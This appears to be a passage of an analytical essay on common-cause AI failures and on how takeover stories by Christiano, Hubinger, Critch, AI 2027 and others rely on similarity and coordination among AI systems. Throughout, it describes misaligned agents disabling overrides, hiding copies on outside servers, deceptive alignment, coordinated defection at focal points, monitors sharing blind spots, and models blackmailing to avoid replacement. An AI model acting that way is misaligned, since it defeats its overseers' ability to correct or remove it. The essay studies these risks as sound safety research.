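The backlog shrinks if B is below about 667 and grows if B is above that. If the bad update disables 600 agents, the technicians clear the backlog in about 11 weeks. If it disables 700, they face 21 new breakdowns on the first day, one more than they can repair, and they fall further behind every day. If they could make 40 repairs a day, the threshold would be about 1,333, so they could recover even if all thousand agents failed.

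Here a common-cause failure starts the damage and contagion keeps it going, again without any system having aims of its own. But the backlog cannot grow forever, because eventually nothing is left to break or help arrives from somewhere the failure did not reach. The loss would be permanent only if the damage reached everybody who could have helped.

Finally, misaligned systems could each exploit the disorder. Suppose the hospital agents have learned to pursue low spending, and a long power cut leaves managers too busy to supervise them. Each agent changes its access settings so that nobody can overrule it, and hides a copy of itself on an outside server. It acts because nobody is watching, and would do the same if it were the only agent in the country. When the power returns, the managers find a thousand agents they cannot remove. The agents acted at the same time because of the power cut,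 without coordinating. If each had acted only because it expected the others to keep the managers occupied, that would be tacit coordination.

This ending requires much more of the systems. They need goals that give them a reason to keep running, the ability to recognise an opportunity, and the means to survive a search by people who have recovered from the original disorder. Gruetzemacher (2026) warns in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that an AI system might leave dormant copies on other devices or persuade people to spare it, then return when they relax their controls. He cites experiments in which models have schemed, pretended to be aligned or resisted shutdown. These results make the necessary goals more plausible, but resisting shutdown in a test is much easier than surviving a determined effort to remove the system.

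| Ending | What the systems need | Aims of their own? | What people must fail to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The damage is fatal on a large scale | Control over services that keep people alive | No | Restore the services in time |
| The damage destroys correction capacity | Control over services that repairs depend on | No | Bring in help from outside the damaged area |
| Misaligned systems exploit the disorder | The ability to entrench themselves and resist removal | Yes | Remove them after order returns |

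The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Systems that exploit the disorder would fit this definition. The other two endings might not, because people might easily switch off every faulty agent and still be unable to repair the damage the agents had done.

### When monitors and repair tools share the flaw

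The backlog calculation assumes that people know which agents are broken and have working tools to repair them. But people may also rely on AI to find and repair the broken agents, and Ghanem warns that systems built on the same model are likely to miss the same flaws.

Suppose each hospital also has a monitoring agent that checks the ordering agent's work, and both agents misread the package codes in the same way. The monitor would report that the shelves are full, so the error might go unnoticed until a nurse found an empty shelf. A technician might then ask an assistant built on the same model what had gone wrong, and it could misread the codes too. The shared flaw would delay both the discovery and the diagnosis of the problem, leaving people less time to prevent a shortage.

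*Defence in depth* means using several independent safeguards so that if one fails, others can still prevent harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as a way of managing AI risks, but notes that models from different developers may share vulnerabilities because they process information in similar ways. The report discusses how such "single points of failure" could harm several sectors at once, but does not claim that the harm would be permanent. It adds that defence in depth may be less effective against systemic risks than against accidents, malfunctions and misuse.

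### Dung and Mai on alignment techniques

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) ask whether techniques for aligning AI systems would fail under the same conditions. They begin with ten safeguards that each have a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail together is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the failures always coincide, the probability is 10%, and ten safeguards are no safer than one.

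Even a small overlap in what causes safeguards to fail can remove most of their protection. If one condition defeats all ten safeguards and arises 1% of the time, the chance that they all fail is at least 1%, even if their other failures are unrelated. That is at least a hundred million times the chance if all their failures were independent.

Dung and Mai chose seven techniques, some already in use and others only proposed, and considered whether each could fail under any of these seven conditions:

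- Developers are unwilling or unable to bear the cost of making systems safe.
- AI capabilities become extreme or increase in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend that they are aligned.
- AI systems collude.
- Narrow training causes broad misconduct, as when models trained to write insecure code also behaved badly in unrelated areas.
- Checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
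- The lessons of alignment training carry over to new situations in dangerous ways.

They ran no experiments of their own, but reasoned about each combination from the published research. The table counts their verdicts.

| Technique | How it is supposed to work | Conditions that could defeat it | Unclear cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training reinforces the ones they prefer | 5 | 0 |
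| AI feedback | Another model rates the answers according to written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1 | 2 |
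| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among weaker AIs, then uses the results to train stronger ones | 2 | 0 |

The techniques that are easiest to add to current training share the most failure conditions. The same six conditions could defeat both AI feedback and weak-to-strong training, and five of them could also defeat human feedback. Dung and Mai attribute this to the training process that all three share. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have fewer weaknesses, but they would reduce performance or require a lot of human labour, so companies may not adopt them. Debate and representation engineering share only one failure condition, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them, though they know of no highly capable general system trained through debate. The shared condition is dangerous generalisation from alignment training, which could defeat six of the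 seven techniques.

These counts do not measure how correlated the failures are or how likely the conditions are. A condition counts against a technique if it creates a "non-negligible" chance of failure, so two techniques could share a condition that nearly always defeats one and rarely defeats the other. Some verdicts are also doubtful. For example, the paper's table lists no problem with deception or collusion for iterated amplification, but Dung and Mai warn in the text that systems trained this way may be prone to both. They call the analysis exploratory and expect later evidence to change it.

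They also left out monitoring and other controls on deployed systems, so their analysis does not show that human correction would fail. The analysis is more relevant to how misalignment could appear in many models at once. If several companies rely on human feedback and something makes it fail, their models could all become misaligned without any contact between them. The ending in which misaligned AIs exploit disorder requires such models, but misalignment alone would not give them the opportunity or the ability to resist removal.

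### What a credible path to permanent harm must specify

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish catastrophe from three permanent outcomes: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover, and *permanent disempowerment*, in which people lose meaningful influence over their future and any realistic way to regain it. A credible account of how a failure leads to one of these outcomes must specify what starts the failure, how its effects spread, which barriers fail and which outcome follows. It must also explain why any survivors could not recover, because evidence that a failure could start and spread does not show that it would be permanent.

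They express the overall risk as

P(permanent outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent outcome without a catastrophe)

where Q is the chance of avoiding all three permanent outcomes if a catastrophe happens. The last term covers paths such as a gradual transfer of decisions to AI systems that people can never reverse. Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate any of these numbers. As an illustration, if a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening and Q is 99%, catastrophes contribute a risk of 0.02 × 0.01, or 1 in 5,000.

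Q alone is a poor guide to whether safeguards are working, because it can fall even when the world becomes safer. Suppose 100 catastrophes are possible, all equally likely, and 95 of them would be recoverable, so Q is 95%. A new safeguard prevents 80 of the recoverable ones and one of the five permanent ones. Of the 19 that remain, 15 are recoverable, so Q falls to 79%.

A country's power grid could be down for a year and still be restored later, so a long disaster isn't necessarily permanent. To call a failure irreversible, Sienicki and Sienicki require a reason why recovery would remain impossible. A loss of coordination could contribute, because people might still have the engineers, spare parts and knowledge but be unable to bring them together without communications or a working government.

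The hospital failure does not meet this standard. A bad update could leave many hospitals without the drug, and patients may die because the vendor did not test the update on a few hospitals first. But nothing in the scenario prevents doctors from telephoning a supplier the following week. Anyone arguing that the failure could become irreversible would have to explain why doctors could no longer get the drug from suppliers and why nobody could ever restore the supply.

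### Reasons to expect recovery, and their limits

A fault does not adapt to efforts to repair it, as an adversary would, and Gruetzemacher bases his response plans on this difference. In an accident, the harmful process stops when people break the links that sustain it, so he recommends automatic circuit breakers like the trading halts on stock exchanges. Against an adversary, people need to be ready to escalate, if necessary to shutting down power supplies, and must remove the threat before they restore service.

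This is a strong reason to think that faulty systems would not entrench themselves, but a weaker reason to expect repairs in time. A collapsed bridge does not resist repair either, but a town that depends on it may run out of food before engineers can rebuild it. Gruetzemacher's accidental cases also include ones where people have relied on AI for so long that they cannot agree to switch it off or have lost essential skills, which a circuit breaker would not restore.

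One correction may repair every copy with the same flaw, as OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o showed. The correction would be least useful if the broken systems ran the power or communications needed to deliver it.

Failures are also usually partial, because local settings differ. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that even a single AI provider has several model families that fail in different ways. Working systems can take over some of the load, and the people who run them can help with repairs. In the example with a tipping point of 667, a few differences in settings could decide whether the technicians recover or fall behind permanently. But partial failure offers less protection if the failed systems include one that everything else needs, such as electricity.

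Societies have recovered from widespread outages before, including the CrowdStrike failure. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that severe disasters in the past left some prospect of recovery, but they do not think this guarantees recovery in future. Past recoveries are a good guide only while people keep the abilities that made them possible. After the CrowdStrike update, organisations had technicians who could repair computers by hand, but a hospital that has relied on AI agents for ten years may have nobody left who knows how to order its supplies. An operator can check whether its staff still have the skills they need by running the service without AI for a week.

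Even a terrible common-cause failure might not threaten humanity's survival. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that causing human extinction would not be easy. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that he and his colleagues considered it possible but extremely difficult. They thought that nuclear war and climate change were unlikely to kill everyone, and that pandemics were a greater threat.

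Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that an AI system in control of humanity could have billions of years to carry out its plans, and could order some people to kill others. This assumes the system has both control and a plan. An agent that has miscounted boxes has neither, and nothing would continue to pursue the survivors after the effects of its mistake ended.

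The objection is therefore strong against the claim that a common-cause failure among faulty systems could cause extinction. People live in many places and do not all depend on the same technology, so some would probably survive even a very widespread failure. A permanent collapse of civilisation is harder to rule out, since it requires only that the survivors can never rebuild, but nobody has shown how an AI fault would prevent rebuilding everywhere. The objection is weaker if the systems are misaligned and people cannot remove them, because humanity could then survive but be permanently disempowered.

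## What Christiano's and Hubinger's scenarios assume about coordination

Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) ends with misaligned systems that people cannot remove. Evan Hubinger used part of Christiano's scenario in a 2020 essay. MIRI, the research institute where Hubinger worked, summarised his essay as arguing that the first AI systems with general abilities would probably be very similar to one another. Both essays describe many systems failing at about the same time. Some steps need only a shared cause or a chain reaction, but others work only if the systems take one another into account, and neither writer clearly marks where the scenario starts to depend on this.

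### Christiano's story, step by step

In Part I of his essay, Christiano describes a society that slowly hands its decisions to systems that pursue whatever is easy to measure, such as the number of reported crimes. Part II is about *influence-seeking* systems, which try to gain and keep control over what happens. In the comments, he explained that his central examples included control of the military as well as the power to persuade people.

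In Christiano's scenario, developers train AI by searching through a vast number of possible systems and keeping those that perform well. A system that seeks influence would perform well in order to be deployed. Christiano did not know how often such systems would arise. They might be common, because many different goals would lead a system to seek influence and few goals match what its developers intend. But training changes a system gradually, so it might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to gain by pretending. On balance, he found it very plausible that influence-seeking systems would appear by default. Jan Kulveit suggested in a comment that seeking influence might take extra computation, in which case rewarding efficient systems would partly suppress it.

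So far, the systems need no contact with one another. Developers who train in similar ways could each end up with influence-seeking systems, even if those systems have different weights and would use influence for different purposes.

At first these systems make themselves useful and look harmless, since that is the best way to gain influence. Giving more responsibility to systems that seem trustworthy strengthens the incentive to seem so. Automated overseers may not help, because they are products of the same kind of training. Occasionally a system misbehaves openly, as when an automated company takes money and disappears. This could serve as a *warning shot*, a smaller failure that reveals a danger while there is still time to act on it. But Christiano adds that people who deal well with small failures may never see a medium-sized one. In that case, their own repairs would explain the lack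 of warning, without any plot to hide the danger.

Meanwhile, people come to depend so heavily on automation that they could not recover from a correlated failure. Christiano argues that this changes the systems' incentives. What they would control after a catastrophe now matters more than staying on good terms with existing institutions, so they stop behaving as intended.

The catastrophe probably starts with a local shock, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems meet conditions unlike those in their training and fail. Their failures create stranger conditions for other systems, which fail in turn, and frightened people make mistakes too. Afterwards, people face powerful influence-seeking systems that they probably cannot get rid of, which Christiano considers the key difference from an ordinary accident.

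| Step in Christiano's story | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Training produces many influence-seeking systems | A common cause, in the form of similar training |
| The systems behave well while they gain influence | A common cause, since each responds to its own incentives |
| Their incentives change once people could not recover | A shared trigger or tacit coordination; Christiano does not specify which |
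| A shock makes a few systems fail | A common cause |
| Their failures make others fail | Contagion |
| People cannot remove the systems that remain | Great strength in each system, or cooperation between them |

### Where contagion gives way to strategy

The cascade doesn't require any agent to have a strategy or know that the others exist. Suppose a flood closes a port, and some hospital agents respond to the missing deliveries by ordering ten times what they need. Drug prices jump. The wholesalers' agents have never dealt with such prices and stop selling, so agents at other hospitals can't find a supplier and fail as well. Because this could happen in a world with no influence-seekers, the cascade can explain the destruction but not who is in control afterwards.

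The change in incentives is harder to explain. People may be unable to recover if thousands of systems fail together, but they can still switch off a system that defects alone, so such a system needs a further reason to act. It might respond to a shared trigger, like the hospital agents that a power cut left unsupervised, or it might act because it expects enough others to act too.

A little algebra shows what the second possibility demands. Suppose a system gains G if enough others defect with it and loses L if too few do, while behaving well gains and loses nothing. If p is the chance it gives to enough others joining in, defecting pays when

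p × G > (1 − p) × L, or p > L / (G + L)

If failure would be nine times as bad for a system as success would be good, the system must be more than 90% sure that enough others will join in before it has reason to defect. All the systems will behave, or all will defect, if that is what each expects of the rest. Growing human dependence on AI reduces the number of systems that must defect for defection to succeed, but does not in itself change what they expect of one another.

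A shock could change those expectations. Every system can observe a war and predict that the others will observe it too, so its outbreak could be a focal point, like the hospitals' contract date. Christiano presents the shock as the first moment when recovery is impossible and as the start of the cascade, but does not discuss whether systems would use it to time their actions. A single system strong enough to survive on its own would not need the others, and the shock could then be only a shared trigger.

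### A coup by every world leader

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, questioned the change in incentives in a comment on the essay. He argued that the systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police one another and make catastrophes less likely. He compared them to the world's political leaders. He said we may already be unable to recover if every leader launched a coup at the same time, but this doesn't make simultaneous coups likely unless the leaders also have strong ways to coordinate and to commit to a deal that would hold afterward.

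Ngo's comparison shows that a mass failure can be impossible to recover from and still be very unlikely. Wei Dai replied that AI systems might have reasons to prefer a catastrophe. They might expect people to unite and take influence back from them if they waited. They might also be able to seize human property in the disorder, or people might give them more power to deal with the emergency.

Wei Dai also cited China's warlord era, which began in 1916, when many military commanders became warlords without especially strong ways to coordinate or commit themselves. He thought there is no wave of coups today because most leaders, especially in rich democracies, can't see how a coup would advance their own values.

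The warlords are a good counterexample to the idea that mass defection requires a binding agreement. But they broke away as central authority collapsed, a common cause that gave each commander his own reason to act. Their situation resembles the period after Christiano's shock more than the calm before it. The warlords also fought one another, and by 1928 the Nationalist government had brought most of them under at least nominal control, so they are better evidence that many actors can break away together than that they can keep what they take.

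Ngo replied that the key issue was whether the systems that stood to gain from a catastrophe could coordinate while other systems opposed them. He thought this would be difficult if each had about as much power as a company has now, but fairly easy if each had as much as a country. Wei Dai asked whether AI systems wouldn't eventually become that powerful if nobody learned to align them. Ngo thought they probably would, though he was very unsure, and said he mostly doubted that things would go badly in this particular way. Wei Dai had also pointed out that systems might cause no catastrophe because they expected to gain control of nearly everything anyway, an outcome he considered almost as bad for humanity.

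The exchange does not settle how likely mass defection is, since neither side had evidence about how AI systems would weigh the risks. Ngo's objection is strong in calm conditions, when both people and rival systems would oppose a lone defector, but weaker after a shock, when a system that doesn't defect may lose out to those that do.

### Dealing with the systems one at a time

About a year later, Ngo reread the essay and found its account of influence-seekers too vague. He asked whether a failure would be irrecoverable only if AI systems controlled armies, or whether control of basic infrastructure would be enough. He also asked how well the systems would have to cooperate to prevent people from targeting them individually. He said he was now less confident in the scenario.

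Cooperation matters just as much in Christiano's version of the story without open destruction. Military leaders find that their automated systems ignore an order, and their attempts to respond run into the same problem. But if a general ordered one system to shut down another, and each sought influence only for itself, the first would have good reason to obey, because it would be rid of a rival. The general would fail only if the systems protected one another or the rival was too strong to shut down.

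Zack M. Davis described Part II as a version of the classic "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until it is strong enough to turn on people, but happening piecemeal across many systems. Unlike a single system, each of these systems has to guess when the others will act.

If the systems did not cooperate, they might achieve only a partial takeover. Carl Shulman could imagine AI systems taking over some countries while people kept control of others, although he thought one extreme or the other was more likely. A partial takeover would leave people with allies, resources, and AI systems that still worked for them.

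AI systems may not need to cooperate if humans are divided. Christiano expected failure to come before a robot army could defeat a unified humanity, because there are easier ways to fail than losing a war. Shulman added that humanity is not unified in practice. Poorly coordinated systems might therefore keep power if people could not agree on which to remove first, or if many people sided with the systems, which Christiano thought likely.

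Christiano does not seem to have thought that his scenario required exceptional coordination. Wei Dai suggested that AI systems could merge their goals or become clones of one another, which would let them avoid the difficulties people have in working together. An economy run by such systems might end up under the control of a single AI system that then took over. Christiano replied that this could compound the risks he had described but would not change the broad outline.

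### Hubinger's case for similar systems

Hubinger's essay is about *takeoff*, the period in which AI develops from its present abilities to ones that transform the world. He calls a takeoff homogeneous if the AI systems in use are much alike, and is most interested in whether they are equally well aligned. Such a takeoff could be fast or slow, and many organisations could take part. He gave five reasons to expect one:

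1. Training an advanced system will cost far more than running it, so its developer will deploy many copies and adapt them to new tasks instead of training new systems.
2. Most other organisations will find it cheaper to buy or license the first advanced system than to train a competitor.
3. Those that do compete, such as governments worried about relying on another country's AI, will copy the method that worked, because a failed training run would be so expensive.
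4. Developers will use each generation of systems to help build the next, which will tend to inherit its alignment or misalignment.
5. By the time smaller and more reckless developers can match the first advanced system, the leading systems will be far ahead of it, so the newcomers' systems will matter little.

The case for imitation is plausible but not conclusive. One commenter supported it by pointing out that rival air forces in the Second World War flew very similar aircraft. Another offered a counterexample: the Manhattan Project developed two types of atomic bomb at once because nobody was sure which would work better. A third asked whether a competitor might skip safety work that did not improve performance, so that aligned and misaligned systems would exist side by side. Hubinger thought that competitors would care about alignment and that copying the earlier method would be the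 safest way to achieve it.

From this likeness he drew four consequences:

1. All the systems will be aligned to about the same degree, so people with aligned AI systems are unlikely to face a rival group of misaligned ones.
2. The systems will find it easy to cooperate, because they have similar structures or even nearly the same weights. Disasters caused by AI systems failing to coordinate or bargain are therefore less likely.
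3. People are unlikely to get a warning shot of *deceptive alignment*, in which a misaligned system behaves well in training so that it can pursue its own goals later. The deceptive systems will be able to wait and defect simultaneously, in a way that people cannot recover from.
4. The alignment of the first advanced system will be critical, because later systems will probably share it.

The first and last of these follow from likeness in alignment, if it exists. Cooperation and simultaneous defection require more than that.

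### From the same goals to the same moment

Suppose that all thousand hospital agents are misaligned in the same way. Before they could defect together as Hubinger describes, several other things would have to be true:

- Their goals would have to be compatible, and not just equally far from what people want.
- Each would need to know or predict that the others shared those goals.
- They would have to settle on the same moment.
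- None could give the plan away beforehand.
- Together, they would have to be strong enough to prevent recovery.

Similarity could help with most of these. A copy might infer, without asking the others, that they think as it does. One commenter pointed out that similar systems may also find it easier to check facts about one another. This makes both promises and threats more believable, so it doesn't always favour cooperation. The same commenter expected similar systems to share ideas about what counts as a fair bargain.

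Timing is harder because the copies work in different hospitals with different records, so one might judge that the moment had come while another did not. They would need to exchange messages, or to all notice an event that each could expect the others to act on. In his replies to commenters, Hubinger treats the ability to coordinate as a separate condition: he describes deceptive systems that share the same goals *and* can coordinate. But his main reason for thinking they could coordinate is that they would be structurally similar.

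Hubinger gives Christiano's "cascading failures" as an example of a simultaneous defection from which people could not recover. In Christiano's cascade, however, systems fail one after another because earlier failures have changed their surroundings. They don't need to choose a moment, and many may not be trying to take power at all. The cascade illustrates how a mass failure could become irrecoverable, but not how a thousand deceptive systems could agree on when to begin.

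The Hugging Face attack of 2026 offers some evidence on both sides. Having the same weights made it easier for the copies to divide work and help one another, as Hubinger would predict, but they still relied heavily on messages to do so and sometimes disagreed.

### Similar in what respect?

Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, objected that Hubinger should always specify how systems are alike. Shah expected them to share algorithms but differ in the data developers used to adapt them, and he thought this data would affect their alignment. Hubinger answered that adapting a sufficiently general system mostly changes which task it does, so if it has some other underlying goal, it will keep that goal in every product.

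Later experiments count against the strongest version of Hubinger's answer. The insecure-code case that Dung and Mai cite shows that even narrow training can change a model's behaviour outside the trained task. This favours Shah's view that products built on the same base model may differ in alignment, but it doesn't show that developers' ordinary changes would usually remove a goal the base model already had.

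Shah also thought that Hubinger's argument about cooperation proved too much, because humans have very similar structures yet still fail to coordinate and bargain. Hubinger replied that AI systems would be much more alike than people are. He was also mainly concerned with bargaining between misaligned AI and people who had aligned AI, which would not happen if the two never existed at the same time. That would remove one source of conflict, but it would not show that misaligned systems could work together.

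Even identical systems can have conflicting aims if their goals are *indexical*, meaning that the goals refer to the system that holds them. Suppose every hospital agent has learned to want the largest budget for its own hospital. The agents have the same weights and training, but they compete for the same money. If they all want total hospital spending to be low instead, their aims don't conflict. Hubinger accepted that AI systems might have indexical goals but expected them to cooperate effectively anyway.

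When Shah asked why misaligned systems would have the same goals, Hubinger gave several reasons. Copies of a system would share its goals, except for those that refer to the system itself. Adapting a system would tend to preserve its goals, and a deceptive system might pass its goals on when it helped to build its successor. Separately trained systems might also develop similar goals, because the same training method would favour the same simple substitutes for what people wanted. Another commenter had expected such failures to produce more random goals, which would make it harder for separately trained systems to form an alliance. Neither Hubinger nor this commenter offered experiments.

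### Why there might be no warning

Shah argued that people would get no warning only if AI systems as a group jumped from being barely able to deceive anyone to being able to take over. He thought the usual arguments against sudden jumps in a single system's abilities apply equally well to a group.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter who later became a well-known AI forecaster, replied that no jump was necessary. He distinguished three abilities that could all improve gradually: taking over the world, deceiving people, and judging whether a takeover would succeed. If systems became good at deception and judgement first, they would not attempt a takeover until they were likely to win, so the first attempt that people saw might succeed.

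Kokotajlo compared this to a mutiny. Sailors who plan to seize a ship keep quiet until enough of the crew are on their side, and the captain may get no warning even though discontent has grown slowly. Shah agreed that people might never see a takeover attempt fail, but he still expected AI systems to be caught deceiving people over smaller matters, since people deceive one another all the time without waiting until they can take over the world.

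The mutiny also shows why numbers can be a problem for the plotters. Suppose each of 1,000 misaligned copies has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misjudging the moment and acting too early in a given year. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that none does so is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If a thousand copies made mistakes independently, each copy's yearly risk would have to be about 1 in 20,000 for a 95% chance of a year without any early move. If the copies always made the same mistakes, a risk of 1 in 1,000 would give a 99.9% chance of no early move, but any mistake would involve all thousand at once. That mistake could be a catastrophe or a warning that nobody could miss, depending on how strong the copies were by then.

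Shah listed other ways a warning could come. Systems might be too incompetent to hide what they were doing, or they might try to deceive people and get caught. They might gamble on a poor plan because developers were about to replace them. A person or another AI system might also expose them. Shah thought homogeneity affected only the chance of exposure by another AI system. Hubinger argued that a coordinated defection would also be less likely to go wrong, and that a deceptive system would have less to fear from replacement if its successor had similar goals.

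A system could leave the work to its successor if it wants total hospital spending to be low, but not if it wants to keep its own position. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, models used blackmail to avoid being replaced. This is weak evidence that systems would be unwilling to step aside, because the scenario was artificial and the replacement might not have shared the model's goals.

Shah and Hubinger disagreed partly because they defined "warning shot" differently. Shah counted laboratory evidence if it could persuade experts, while Hubinger required a deployed model to cause obvious harm in the real world. At Kokotajlo's request, Shah gave numerical estimates for several kinds of warning. He assumed no sudden jump in abilities, and that AI systems capable of each level of harm would be doing a significant amount of work before anyone had solved the problem.

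| Kind of warning | Shah's example | His estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, with some actual damage | An assistant pretends not to know how to use a scheduling tool | 95% |
| Comparable to a crime | An AI system in charge of a company embezzles money | 90% |
| Major damage | An AI system hides a plan to blow up an enemy building and carries it out | 60% |
| Attempted takeover | An AI system tries to take over the world and fails | 20% |

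The Hugging Face attack is probably closest to the second row, since breaking into a company's computers is generally a crime. It may not meet Hubinger's definition, because the agents were being tested and were not a released product, but it did harm an outside company. The attack also shows that copies can coordinate without waiting for the best moment to act. But these agents were trying to do well on a test and had nothing to gain by waiting. Systems with long-term aims might behave quite differently.

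### Without coordination, or without likeness

Even if the systems in Christiano's story do not coordinate, similar training can still produce many influence-seekers, a shock can still set off a cascade, and each system can use the disorder for its own ends. But the story loses the idea that systems defect because they expect others to. It is also harder to explain why people could not remove the surviving systems one by one, perhaps with the help of their rivals. Permanent loss of control would then require some systems to be strong enough to hold out alone, or people to be too divided or badly damaged to act.

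Christiano's cascade can still happen if the systems are not alike, because very different systems can depend on one another. Different influence-seekers could also reach an agreement. But if influence-seeking were a flaw in a few systems rather than a common product of training, other systems might help people recover. Christiano's scenario therefore requires systems to share a tendency to seek influence, but not the same weights or ultimate goals.

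Hubinger's essay depends more heavily on both. His reasons for expecting similar systems don't depend on coordination, and neither does his warning that the first advanced system's alignment could determine that of its successors. But without coordination, the systems would need a shared trigger to defect simultaneously, such as a power cut that led every copy to judge independently that it could act safely. The claim that people would get no warning would then depend on each copy being patient and judging its chances well, as Kokotajlo describes.

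All four of Hubinger's consequences depend on the systems being alike. Dissimilar systems might still agree to defect together, but they would first have to find compatible goals and learn to trust one another, and an aligned system might report them. If the systems are all misaligned in the same way, there is no aligned system to report them, even without an agreement to keep quiet.

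## How later takeover stories use similarity and coordination

A takeover story can assume that AI systems are alike, that they act together, or both. In *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, Clarke and Martin (2021) compared seven scenarios in which AI systems with undesirable goals end up making the most important decisions about the future. Three variables were enough to tell the scenarios apart: whether AI abilities jump suddenly, whether one system or many take over, and what goals the systems pursue. Clarke and Martin also listed several other variables, with separate entries for how similar the systems are and whether they cooperate or fight.

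Clarke and Martin then set similarity and coordination aside. One footnote says that similarity has important consequences for cooperation and conflict, as Hubinger had argued in *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, and another leaves cooperation and conflict to a future post. The two variables reappear only once, in the discussion of the influence-seeking systems in Christiano's 2019 essay. Clarke and Martin suggest that people would lose control sooner if these systems had similar goals or were good at cooperating, because the systems could then pool their resources. But systems with similar goals would still have to cooperate to do this.

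In a follow-up post written with Clarke's help, Martin examines the mistakes people would have to make, the competitive pressure on them, the abilities an AI system would need to take over, and how far developers could fix misbehaviour as it appeared. The post does not discuss similarity further, and it presents interaction mainly as conflict, in two new scenarios. In one, military AI systems misjudge one another and their own chances of winning, and fight wars that nobody can stop. In the other, automated companies cheat one another until they turn to violence, killing people as a side effect.

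The follow-up also explains why Christiano's influence-seekers would take over during a crisis, partly by calling the crisis "a Schelling point where different systems can coordinate to strike". A Schelling point is a focal point that lets systems coordinate tacitly, without communicating. Christiano's own account of the crisis does not mention this kind of coordination. The addition is a reasonable guess about how the systems might behave, but it makes the takeover depend on what they expect of one another, whereas contagion could be enough in Christiano's version.

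The choice of variables affects only part of the danger that researchers had in mind. Clarke and two colleagues asked AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among several explanations. On average, respondents gave 16% to a single superintelligent system, 18% to the gradual loss of control in Part I of Christiano's essay, 16% to the influence-seekers in Part II, 26% to war and misuse combined, and 25% to other scenarios. Of the first three, only the influence-seekers clearly raise the question of whether many systems would turn on people together.

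### Seven stories compared

Two influential stories appeared in 2021. On 31 March, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Its main story, "The Production Web", describes automated companies that form an economy that doesn't need people. On 7 April, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, in which AI systems take control of the instruments that people use to judge them.

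In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), Cotra imagines a company that trains one very capable model and deploys many copies of it. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky asks whether AI systems would win if they tried to overthrow humanity.

Three more works appeared in 2025. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and four co-authors, follows a fictional American company and its Chinese rival as they race to build more capable AI. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, includes a story about an AI called Sable that escapes its developer's control. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and five co-authors argue that people could lose influence over their societies without a sudden seizure of power.

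| Story | What the systems share | Must they communicate or expect one another's moves? | Does the author argue for this? | What remains without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critch, 2021 | Training for productivity, and pressure to compete | Yes, to trade, but not to plan against people | Yes, because trade is profitable | Pressure to automate, but no self-sufficient economy |
| Christiano, 2021 | Training to make results look good | Probably, to disable all the sensors at once | He leaves it open | Widespread deception, which some sensors might reveal |
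| Cotra, 2022 | Weights and training | Yes, unless one copy could win alone | The opening summary treats the copies as one agent | Many copies that deceive people for reward |
| Karnofsky, 2022 | Human-level skills and goals opposed to people's | Yes | No, he states it as a premise | Separate revolts, with other systems possibly on the human side |
| *AI 2027* | Weights and memory within one company; nothing similar is needed between the rivals | Yes | Yes, by describing how it happens | Misaligned copies, and perhaps war between the rivals |
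| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Weights and goals | Yes, among the copies | Mostly assumed, since the copies count as one system | One system that may be strong enough alone |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | The ability to replace human labour | No | Not needed | The whole argument |

### Copies that a company builds to work together

*AI 2027* gives the most explicit account of coordination. In it, an American company runs hundreds of thousands of copies of a model called Agent-4 as a research organisation. The copies share a memory and exchange ideas in a form that people can't read. The company built them to work as a team, so no copy has to guess what the others will do. But training has left Agent-4 misaligned, so the copies undermine research that might expose them, and they plan to make the next model loyal to Agent-4 instead of the company.

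The story has two endings. In one, the company cuts off the shared memory. The copies must then communicate in ordinary text, which makes them easier to monitor and question, and the company eventually shuts them down. In the other, the company presses on. Agent-4's successor makes a deal with the Chinese system, and the two design a new system that serves both and later kills nearly everyone.

In these endings, the claim that copies inside one company could act together is better supported than the claim that rivals could make a deal, because developers have commercial reasons to build teams of agents. In the Hugging Face attack, copies coordinated even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them. Rival systems with different goals might both prefer a guaranteed share of the future to a war, so they wouldn't have to be alike to make a deal. But each would need some way to trust the other to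 keep its promise. Without that, they would probably fight each other, which could be disastrous for people but would not be a joint takeover.

### Losing control without a conspiracy

Critch wanted a story in which humanity dies out but no person or AI system is the main cause. In the Production Web, several technology companies sell software that can manage a business. Firms that use it negotiate faster and make more money than firms that don't. Before long, mostly automated companies in mining, construction, manufacturing and utilities are trading mainly with one another. They replace their last human workers and stop using banks because banks are too slow, which leaves regulators without a paper trail.

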